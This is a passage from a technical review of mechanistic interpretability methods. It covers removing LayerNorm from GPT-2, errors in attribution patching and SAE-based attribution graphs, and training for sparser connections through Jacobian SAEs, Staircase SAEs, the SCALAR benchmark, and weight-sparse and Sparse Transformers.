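Attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from a gradient, should also have improved. Normalisation discards a vector's length, so the gradient is zero in the direction of the residual stream vector, and a patch in that direction appears to have no effect. Researchers had long suspected this was a main reason for the method's poor results on the residual stream.

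Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes the gradient estimate of activation patching more accurate. Using 480 prompts for indirect object identification, they patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, both exactly and with the gradient estimate, and added up the errors over all token positions. Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference to the error, which rose by an average of 0.026 per layer with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

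This suggests that LayerNorm wasn't the main source of error for these patches, but the result covers only one task and one patch site. Replacing the entire residual stream at a position is a large change that passes through every later softmax and MLP, and their errors could easily hide LayerNorm's. Switching off one feature is a much smaller change, and the balance between the sources of error may differ. The task also depends heavily on which name certain heads attend to, so errors from the softmax may be unusually large.

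Results for RelP also suggest caution, since its biggest improvement over attribution patching was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Normalisation may matter more there than in the residual stream, but RelP also freezes the activation gates, which could equally explain the improvement. A test on single SAE features at several sites would be more informative than another test on the residual stream.

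#### Confidence neurons

Removing LayerNorm also removes a mechanism the model uses to lower its confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, write in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they make the final vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident in its answer.

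The contribution (3, 0) would affect the logits only through the normalisation scale if the output matrix used only the second entry. Adding it lowers the second output from 1.414 to 1.131, but direct logit attribution gives it a score of zero. An attribution graph with frozen scales would miss such a feature.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. Setting any of them to its average value raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. In the control, it raised the loss by a smaller amount than in the original, and they have no good explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning weakened these neurons.

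The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which means the model became more certain. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives 0.0019 for the original model, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests the correct figure is 0.019. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the confidence neurons is not the only cause, since the change is so large.

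Heimersheim argued that if a model can work without LayerNorm, then freezing the scale in attributions probably doesn't hide any important behaviour. Confidence neurons are a minor counterexample. The argument also has a gap, because GPT-2 only works without LayerNorm after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model may do the scale's job in another way.

#### First tokens

In ordinary transformers, the vector at the first position is often far longer than those at other positions. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, like the vectors at other positions. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss.

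Researchers link these long vectors to attention sinks, where a head gives much of its attention to the first token, possibly to avoid moving information when the head isn't needed. In the original model, 55 per cent of heads gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention. The share fell to 45 per cent without LayerNorm, so most sinks remained even though the long vectors were gone.

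The differences in attention and confidence limit what researchers can conclude about the original GPT-2 from a circuit in the new model. A circuit for subject-verb agreement might well be the same in both, but a researcher would have to test it in the original to show that.

### Two meanings of "exact"

A frozen graph and a model without LayerNorm both have edges that one could call exact, but the word means different things. The difference is visible in the second output of the earlier example, before and after removing the contribution (3, 0):

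| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with the scale frozen at 3.536 | 1.131 | 1.131 |
| Model with RMSNorm | 1.131 | 1.414 |
| Model with a fixed scale of 3.536 | 1.131 | 1.131 |

The frozen calculation is exact in that all the contributions add up to 1.131 on this prompt. It correctly predicts the effect of removing a contribution in the model with the fixed scale, but not in the model with RMSNorm.

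This is true only for direct edges to a feature's pre-activation score, with everything in between held fixed. If a change passes through an MLP or alters an attention pattern, a linear edge can be wrong even in a model without normalisation.

### Dynamic Tanh and models trained without normalisation

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces normalisation with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each entry of the vector separately, where $\alpha$ is a learned constant. It does not compute a scale from the whole vector, so subtracting (3, 0) from the input (3, 4) leaves the second output unchanged.

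DyT only partly solves the problem for circuits, because features rarely line up with single entries and still interact wherever they share one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, one feature adds (2, 2) and another adds (2, −2). Each alone gives a first output of tanh(1) = 0.76. Together they give tanh(2) = 0.96, far less than the 1.52 from adding their separate outputs. Baroni and colleagues similarly argue that DyT is still a nonlinear function whose role in the model nobody understands.

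DyT is useful for interpretability mainly because its derivatives are simple. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, fine-tuned a 216,000-parameter model to use DyT instead of LayerNorm. They needed this for Jacobian SAEs, which penalise the derivatives between features during training. With LayerNorm, each output entry depends on every input entry, so computing those derivatives requires a large intermediate term.

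*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, a later function of the same kind, does better than both LayerNorm and DyT. It found that models with Derf had a higher training loss than models with normalisation but generalised better. Performance may not be a reason to keep LayerNorm, but replacing it with Derf would still leave a nonlinear step before every layer.

Researchers can train small models without normalisation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) calls this standard practice in mechanistic interpretability and trains its own small transformers on arithmetic without RMSNorm. Direct logit attribution is exact in such models. On modular addition, for example, it attributes 88 to 99 per cent of the correct answer's logit to the MLPs. Versions trained with RMSNorm showed the same overall patterns, but the differences between architectures were smaller, and ablating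 attention or the MLPs separated their roles less cleanly.

Training a large model this way is much harder. Heimersheim mentions TinyModel, a language model with four layers, and reports hearsay that larger models need a low learning rate and great care. Fading normalisation out during training may be easier. Kanavalau and colleagues did this with models of 1 to 30 million parameters that learned to write simple children's stories. The loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent when they kept the final normalisation, and by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent when they removed that too, excluding one failed run. They haven't tried it in large-scale training of modern language models.

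### Feature circuits without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues suggest testing whether the method of Marks and colleagues works better on models without LayerNorm. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so whether removing normalisation makes feature circuits smaller or more faithful is an open question. Turner and colleagues use transcoder features in a one-layer model without normalisation, but they didn't compare it with a normalised version. Fillingham and colleagues compare different kinds of SAE, but only in one small model with DyT.

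The closest work uses whole heads and MLPs as nodes. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, aimed to prove properties of circuits mathematically, which the division in LayerNorm makes harder. Somani removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that used LeakyReLU neurons and sparsemax attention, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Removing them raised the loss by only 0.0087.

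Without the final LayerNorm, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so one can calculate exactly how much the stream can change before the answer does. Suppose the correct token leads a rival by a margin $m$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. If no entry of the stream changes by more than $\epsilon$, the answer is safe as long as

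$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i|}$$

With a margin of 2 and a sum of 100, the limit is 0.02. Somani calculated these limits for a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one attention head to the logits. Somani proved that it gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, with a limit of at least 0.015 on each.

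Somani had replaced the head's attention pattern with a short program and retrained its value and output matrices, so that circuit isn't the one the model learned. The replacement was made because circuits found in the unmodified model kept failing on new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit got 255 of 256 new prompts right, and the first to get them all right contained all 144 attention heads. Somani didn't compare these results with a version that kept LayerNorm, so removing it may still have helped, but it didn't make these circuits both small and exact.

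Researchers could test whether removing LayerNorm improves feature circuits by training SAEs or transcoders on two versions of GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning, one with LayerNorm and one without. Reusing the original model's dictionaries would be unfair because fine-tuning changes the activations. The test would then compare circuits with the same number of nodes on the same tasks, including how well each edge predicts the effect of switching off its source.

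## Where linear attribution goes wrong

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 didn't clearly improve attribution patching on the residual stream. Much of the method's error must therefore come from elsewhere. The attention softmax and the MLPs are still nonlinear, and an SAE adds another nonlinear step that determines which features are active.

### Saturated attention

A softmax is almost flat when one position has nearly all the attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first scores 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching its key lowers that score by 8, and the weight drops to 0.119. The real drop is 0.88, but the gradient at the starting point predicts only 0.02. If the logit difference changes by 2 per unit of attention weight, attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.04 instead of −1.76, and the node will probably fall below the threshold.

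In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found such cases in Pythia-12B. They took a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, and patched in activations from the same prompt about Beijing. For many of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low, the patch changed the attention weights a lot. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this gives −1.76. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

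A feature in the residual stream feeds queries, keys and values at once. For SAE features, Li recomputes the attention weights at the position of the intervention and treats the rest of the layer as linear. This softmax correction doesn't apply to attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns.

### Curvature in later layers

A simple precaution with MLP neurons is to use their values after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do. This removes the error from the neuron's own activation function, but not the error from later layers, which matters more. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the curvature of the output measure was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

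They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion instead:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the node's value and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. Suppose a feature with activation $a$ supplies both factors of a product in a gated MLP, so that $m = a^2$. Lowering $a$ from 3 to 1 changes $m$ by −8. The gradient predicts 6 × (−2) = −12, and the second-order term adds 4, which gives the right answer. The correction can't help with a ReLU that switches off along the way, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink.

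Results varied by task and model. On IOI in GPT-2, a single correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18 to 12 per cent of the range of true effects. When Zhang and Wang split the patch into five smaller steps and corrected each one, the error fell to 3 per cent. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 61 to 57 per cent. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, although five steps reduced it to 18 per cent.

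The correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each node. An exact patch of the same node takes less compute, since it needs only one forward pass. The correction is therefore less useful than the diagnosis, which is that a node's own activation function is a poor guide to whether to trust its score.

### Effects that cancel

A neuron can raise the answer's logit directly and also lower it through a later layer. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. But if the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the two cancel and the neuron scores zero. Marks and colleagues' algorithm discards low-scoring nodes before it scores any edges, so it would miss both routes.

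Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of +1. In a 12-layer model, one pass blocks the neuron's own layer, so the average is taken over the other 11 and comes to 1/11, or about 0.09. That score is still too low, but it is no longer zero. In Pythia-12B, two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected were neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

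The softmax correction and GradDrop make up AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues recommend for a single pair of prompts. GradDrop is less useful over many prompts because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging already reduces it. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on the parts of attention heads and on neurons, but not on SAE features.

### Features near the cutoff

The dictionary's rule for selecting active features can cause larger errors than any of these. In Li's experiments on five pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature usually changed which features were active at the next layer. Attribution graphs, as normally used, ignore such changes.

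Li defines a feature's margin as how far its score is from the point where its selection would change. With $z_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th largest score,

$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} z_i - \max(z_{(k+1)}, 0) & \text{if feature } i \text{ is active} \\ z_i - \max(z_{(k)}, 0) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

A feature's margin is its score under ReLU, and its score minus its threshold under JumpReLU. Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins.

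Two ways of predicting the activations after an intervention start from the same estimate, $\widehat{\Delta \mathbf{z}}$, of how all the scores change:

$$\hat{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{standard}} = \mathbf{f} + P\,\widehat{\Delta \mathbf{z}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{z} + \widehat{\Delta \mathbf{z}})$$

The standard graph uses $P$ to keep only the changes for features that were already active. The margin graph adds the changes to every score and then selects the top $k$ again.

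Suppose $k = 2$ and an intervention lowers the second of three scores by 0.2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Margin before | 2.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score after | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| True activation after | 5.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Standard graph | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Margin graph | 5.0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The standard graph predicts a change of 0.2 in one feature. In fact, one feature drops by 3.0 and another rises by 2.9.

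The margin graph is exact whenever the model's layer responds linearly to the intervention, so any error it makes comes from curvature in that layer. Li measures the error as the length of the mistake divided by the length of the true change in activations. Zero is perfect, and predicting no change scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.97 in the example. The median errors between layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M were:

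| Dictionaries | Feature zeroed: standard | Feature zeroed: margin | Feature reduced by 10%: standard | Feature reduced by 10%: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| TopK, model trained on deduplicated data | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, model trained on deduplicated data | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Small interventions seldom push a feature across its activation threshold, so a graph that passes a test with 10 per cent changes can still fail badly when someone switches a feature off.

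With ReLU, zeroing one feature still moved some other feature across zero in 69 per cent of cases. This did little harm, because ReLU activations don't jump at the cutoff as TopK and JumpReLU activations do. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries also differ in their training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function. Li didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, so the size of the problem in them is unknown.

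Predicting which features will become active requires both the margin and the predicted score change. Across the five TopK pairs, the margin graph's predictions were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time and included 82 to 92 per cent of the features that became active. On the first pair in the table, choosing the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43 per cent of the time, even when Li supplied the correct number of features, and choosing those with the largest predicted increases was right 3 per cent of the time.

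Selecting again also matters more than correcting the softmax. On that pair, the softmax correction alone lowered the error for zeroed features only from 0.739 to 0.731. With a new selection, the error was 0.121 without the correction and 0.072 with it. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at a position together, the margin graph had a slightly higher error than the standard one, 0.670 against 0.631. Integrated gradients with five points and a new selection had an error of 0.124.

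When only the new activations are needed, the margin graph was slower than rerunning the layer exactly on an A100 graphics processor. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and rerunning took 2.9. Rerunning was still faster at 768 interventions. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph was faster from 192 interventions upward.

### Better features, worse output

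One would expect a better prediction of the features to give a better prediction of the model's answer. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, with 200 prompts of the form "The authors near the table". Each intervention changed one layer 3 feature at the last word. Li then wrote each graph's predicted layer 4 activations into the original run, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true one. The table gives the average error over the 4,893 interventions with a large enough effect:

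| Layer 4 activations written into the model | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact activations did worse than assuming nothing changed, so the margin graph's remaining mistakes can't be the main problem. Li attributes this to holding the SAE's error term at its pre-intervention value during the test.

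In the earlier swap between features 2 and 3, if their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the reconstruction moves by $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 2.9^2}$, or about 4.2, while the activation vector may have moved by only 0.2. In the real model, the error term also changes and cancels almost all of this jump, but if the error term is held fixed, the whole jump reaches the later layers. The mismatch is less extreme in real dictionaries, where the features that entered or left the active set typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the activation vector moved.

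The test covers one task and one pair of dictionaries, but the same problem appeared when Li predicted features two layers ahead. Converting the predicted middle-layer features back into an activation vector gave errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Carrying the change through both layers in the residual stream and computing features only at the end gave an error of 0.053. The margin graph is therefore suitable for predicting which features switch on or off, but predictions further downstream should include the change in the error term.

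The cutoff also explains part of the disagreement between graphs from different training seeds. Li wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from another, and used these combinations to translate the graph. The translation recovered 85 per cent of the original graph's squared size using all the second SAE's features, but 47 per cent using only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the difference, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth. Dropping the features just below the cutoff therefore makes graphs from different seeds look more different than they are.

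### Checking scores against exact interventions

Checking only the highest scores reveals false alarms, but it gives a poor idea of the error in all the other scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a sample across the whole range first. Adapted to SAE features on a single prompt, the routine is:

1. List the nodes that could have an effect. For zero ablation, these are the active features and the error nodes. With paired prompts, they are the nodes whose values differ.
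2. Sort the list by absolute score, divide it into eight equal groups, and pick four to eight nodes at random from each.
3. Measure each one exactly. Change the node's contribution to the activation vector and run the rest of the model normally, without holding later features or error terms fixed. To check an edge, run the later SAE's encoder again so that it makes a new selection.
4. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect, take the median of these errors, and add it to every score that remains unmeasured.
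5. Spend the rest of the budget on measuring the nodes with the largest scores.

Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Using the median shifts the other scores by 0.03, while using the mean would shift them by 0.12 because of the one estimate that is off by 0.50.

On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time on the largest scores alone. A shift calculated from the largest scores instead of a spread-out sample made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so someone who only wants the top few nodes doesn't need the shift. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on SAE features, where jumps at the cutoff could make the errors less uniform. If the sampled errors don't mostly share a sign,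 it is better to skip step 4.

An important node could still have a tiny score and be overlooked. To look for such nodes, Kramár and colleagues patch many random subsets of the nodes together. For each unverified node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on the differences then gives an upper limit on the effect of any overlooked node. The limit assumes that effects within a subset roughly add up, so it is less reliable when features can substitute for one another.

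## Training for fewer connections

Checking edges exactly is practical only when there are few of them. Pruning can remove weak edges after training, but one can also train the dictionary, or the model itself, to have fewer connections. The goal is interaction sparsity, which is high when a few connections between features are enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

### Why separate dictionaries connect densely

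An SAE's training loss depends on its reconstruction error and on how many features are active, but not on how those features connect to features in other SAEs. Two SAEs can therefore both be sparse while nearly every active feature in one affects nearly every active feature in the other.

Some of these connections come from repeated features. Fillingham and colleagues point to a circuit found by Marks and colleagues in which several plural-noun features in different layers are densely connected. Three such features in one layer and four in the next can produce 12 edges, where a single shared feature would need one. Feature splitting can also add connections when two layers split a concept differently. For example, an "animal" feature in one layer might connect to separate features for cats, dogs and lizards in the next, even if the model only carries the information forward.

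Other connections are real but weak. Suppose two earlier features each add 0.5 to a later feature's score, and 48 others each add 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 leaves only two edges in the graph, but the removed edges contributed 0.96 of the total score of 1.96.

### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add the connections to the loss. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and one on its output $\mathbf{y}$, and penalise the derivatives of the output features $f'_i$ with respect to the input features $f_j$:

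$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f'_i}{\partial f_j}$$

The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, but only the entries between active features matter. With $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 entries, which can be computed with three matrix multiplications for a GPT-2-style MLP. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so training with the penalty takes only slightly longer than training two SAEs separately.

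For Pythia-410M, a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. Larger values mainly harmed the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on models with random weights, where the Jacobians were less sparse and the penalty helped less. This difference is reassuring because ordinary SAE features can get plausible explanations even in random models.

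Each entry in the Jacobian is a derivative, which describes only small changes, so a larger change to an input feature could have a large effect even where the entry is near zero. To test this, the researchers lowered the activations of input features, which had a median of 2.5, by 1. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of pairs. But they chose the pairs from features that were already active, so the test provides little evidence about features that switch on after an intervention.

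The formula covers only the MLP. Fillingham and colleagues extended it to the whole block, including the residual connection, but only with Dynamic Tanh in place of LayerNorm. At the width of GPT-2 Small, LayerNorm's derivatives form a matrix of about 590,000 entries per token, which they considered too large to compute at every training step. LayerNorm may still be practical, because code could multiply by this matrix without storing it. Apart from the learned scaling, the matrix is a multiple of the identity minus two rank-one matrices.

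### Staircase SAEs

Fillingham and colleagues propose changing the architecture of the dictionaries instead of the loss. Staircase SAEs share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix across all layers. The first SAE uses the first block of features, the second uses the first two blocks, and so on. If a plural feature passes through three layers unchanged, all three SAEs can use the same feature, and the graph needs only an edge from each copy to the next.

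Each layer has its own biases, which can switch off earlier features that aren't useful at that layer. Sharing the weights keeps the total number of parameters within about 1.5 per cent of the total for separate SAEs with one block each. Between 55 and 75 per cent of the active features at a layer came from earlier blocks. Sharing only worked when training at every layer could adjust all the weights that layer used. When training at later layers couldn't change earlier blocks, those layers hardly used them.

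### The SCALAR benchmark

To compare these dictionaries, Fillingham and colleagues built SCALAR, which measures how quickly a model's behaviour breaks down as someone cuts connections between two SAEs:

1. Score every possible edge with integrated gradients, using five points between zero and the feature's activation. Take the root mean square of the scores over 576 samples, and rank the edges.
2. Keep the top $n$ edges and cut the rest. For each later feature, this means zeroing all the earlier features not connected to it, running the part of the model between the SAEs, and recording only that later feature's activation.
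3. Put the resulting activations back into the model and measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over 50 prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 35 values of $n$ from 1 to 262,144, and plot the divergence against $n$. The area under this curve is the absolute score. Dividing it by the number of possible edges gives the relative score.

Lower is better for both. A pair of dictionaries does well if a few edges bring the model close to its original predictions.

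#### Why the two scores disagree

On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by about 60 per cent over ordinary TopK SAEs across MLP blocks, and by 63 per cent across whole transformer blocks. The absolute scores are much less flattering. Across transformer blocks, the total was 29 per cent worse:

| Transformer block | Possible edges, compared with TopK | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
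|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times as many | −7% | −53% |
| Second | 6 times | +65% | −73% |
| Third | 12 times | +107% | −83% |
| Fourth | 20 times | +126% | −89% |

Each TopK SAE has 512 features, so a pair has 262,144 possible edges. The Staircase SAEs around the fourth transformer block have 2,048 and 2,560 features, so they have over five million possible edges, 20 times as many. For this pair, the area under the Staircase curve is 2.26 times as large as the area under the TopK curve, but dividing each area by the number of possible edges gives Staircase an 89 per cent improvement. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can improve this relative score, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

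The curves for both kinds of SAE also stop at 262,144 edges, so the Staircase area at the fourth block covers only a twentieth of the possible edges. The relative score divides that area by the total number of possible edges, so it would show a 95 per cent improvement even if the two curves were identical. Across MLP blocks, Staircase pairs have twice as many possible edges, so identical curves would show a 50 per cent improvement. The total absolute score across MLP blocks did improve by 19 per cent, but all of that improvement came from the first block.

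The absolute score is more useful to someone who wants a small graph because it compares the dictionaries at equal numbers of edges. Staircase SAEs improved this score in the first block and worsened it in the others. On GPT-2 Small, they also improved the relative score by 39 per cent, but the same caution applies. Human raters found their features on that model about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

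#### Jacobian SAEs on the benchmark

The two scores agree for Jacobian SAEs, which have as many possible edges as the TopK SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall gain of 8.5 per cent across the MLPs. The score improved by 25 per cent in the second layer and 10 per cent in the third, but it was 14 per cent worse in the fourth and seven times as large in the first. The first layer's scores are so small that this increase hardly affects the total. The layer scores in the paper's appendix add up to a gain of only about 1 per cent, so the overall figure may be a mistake. These results also use the best of 12 penalty strengths for each layer, and the same score was used to choose them.

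The penalty removes connections, but it makes reconstruction worse. SCALAR compares the cut model with the original, so its score reflects both effects. When Fillingham and colleagues compared the cut model with one that used the same SAEs and all their connections, the best penalties lowered the score by 77 to 91 per cent in the first three layers. In the fourth layer, every penalty still made the score worse.

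### Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders

A Jacobian SAE can have few strong connections on each token but hundreds overall, because a feature may depend on different earlier features in different contexts. A stricter approach is to use the same set of allowed connections for all inputs.

One researcher tried this on Pythia-70M, with CLTs for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. The method learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones for the matrix $V$ of virtual weights between each pair of dictionaries. Leaving out biases, attention and normalisation scales, the later features are

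$$\mathbf{f}' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} (M_u \odot V_u)\,\mathbf{f}_u\Big)$$

where $u$ runs over the earlier dictionaries. A penalty on the mask removes connections. Each training step also runs the dictionaries in the usual way on the model's real activations, and a loss term keeps the two sets of activations close. This discourages the masked version from finding a different mechanism that gives the same outputs.

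The mask can remove the interference that makes ordinary virtual weights hard to read, and unlike TWERA it can keep inhibitory connections. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense. The results are preliminary. Reconstruction was poor, many features died during training, and the researcher doubted that the 100 connections were much more informative than a list of the largest ordinary weights. The attention patterns and normalisation scales also came from the original model. Memory is another obstacle, because there are over a billion possible connections between two dictionaries of 32,768 features each.

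### Weight-sparse transformers

One can also change the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. The features are the model's own neurons, attention channels and single coordinates of the residual stream, with no dictionary, and each nonzero weight is a possible edge.

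After every training step, their method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. About a quarter of the activations are nonzero.

The models learned to write Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with the same pretraining loss.

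The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing quote.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough that the list needs two closing brackets. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found this error in the unpruned model.

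These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are built for dense matrices, so most of the zeros save no time. Increasing the total number of parameters improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The benefit is certainty about the connections. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, at a "terrible cost". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

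#### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model doesn't do. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these words a probability above 95 per cent. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

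Some nodes also meant different things before and after pruning. One was active on men's names in the full model and on women's names in the circuit. Normalisation also let the search score well with artificially small circuits. Removing most of the nodes makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation scales up what remains, and a weak effect in favour of the right word becomes a strong one. Holding the scale at the original model's values made the circuits much larger.

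Drori blames the search method rather than weight-sparse training. Drori's tests also set removed nodes to zero, which Drori suspects may be less faithful than setting them to averages, as Gao and colleagues do. Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits ruins performance, but they say the circuits wouldn't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. The sixteenfold figure should therefore be read as describing how small a working subnetwork can be, which isn't necessarily the size of the mechanism the model uses.

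### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the sparsity in the MLP's neurons instead of the weights. Their MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here the model's own MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder, so there is no reconstruction error. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

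They trained 35 models, combining seven MLP widths with four limits on the number of active neurons and a version without a limit. The loss closely followed

$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256 and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 costs as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width gains. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active on each token. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons, so the sparse one needs eight times the width. That is a much smaller penalty than for weight-sparse models, although nobody has tested it at a larger scale.

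The sparse model's neurons were much easier to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether a passage activates it with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for the dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A dense model of the same width scored 67 per cent, so most of the gain comes from the sparsity.

#### The "eat" circuit

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98 per cent probability. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserves it when all other neurons are set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the original probability. Some neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and a named character,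 and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and "eat".

Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation sharply reduced the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate", and made unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

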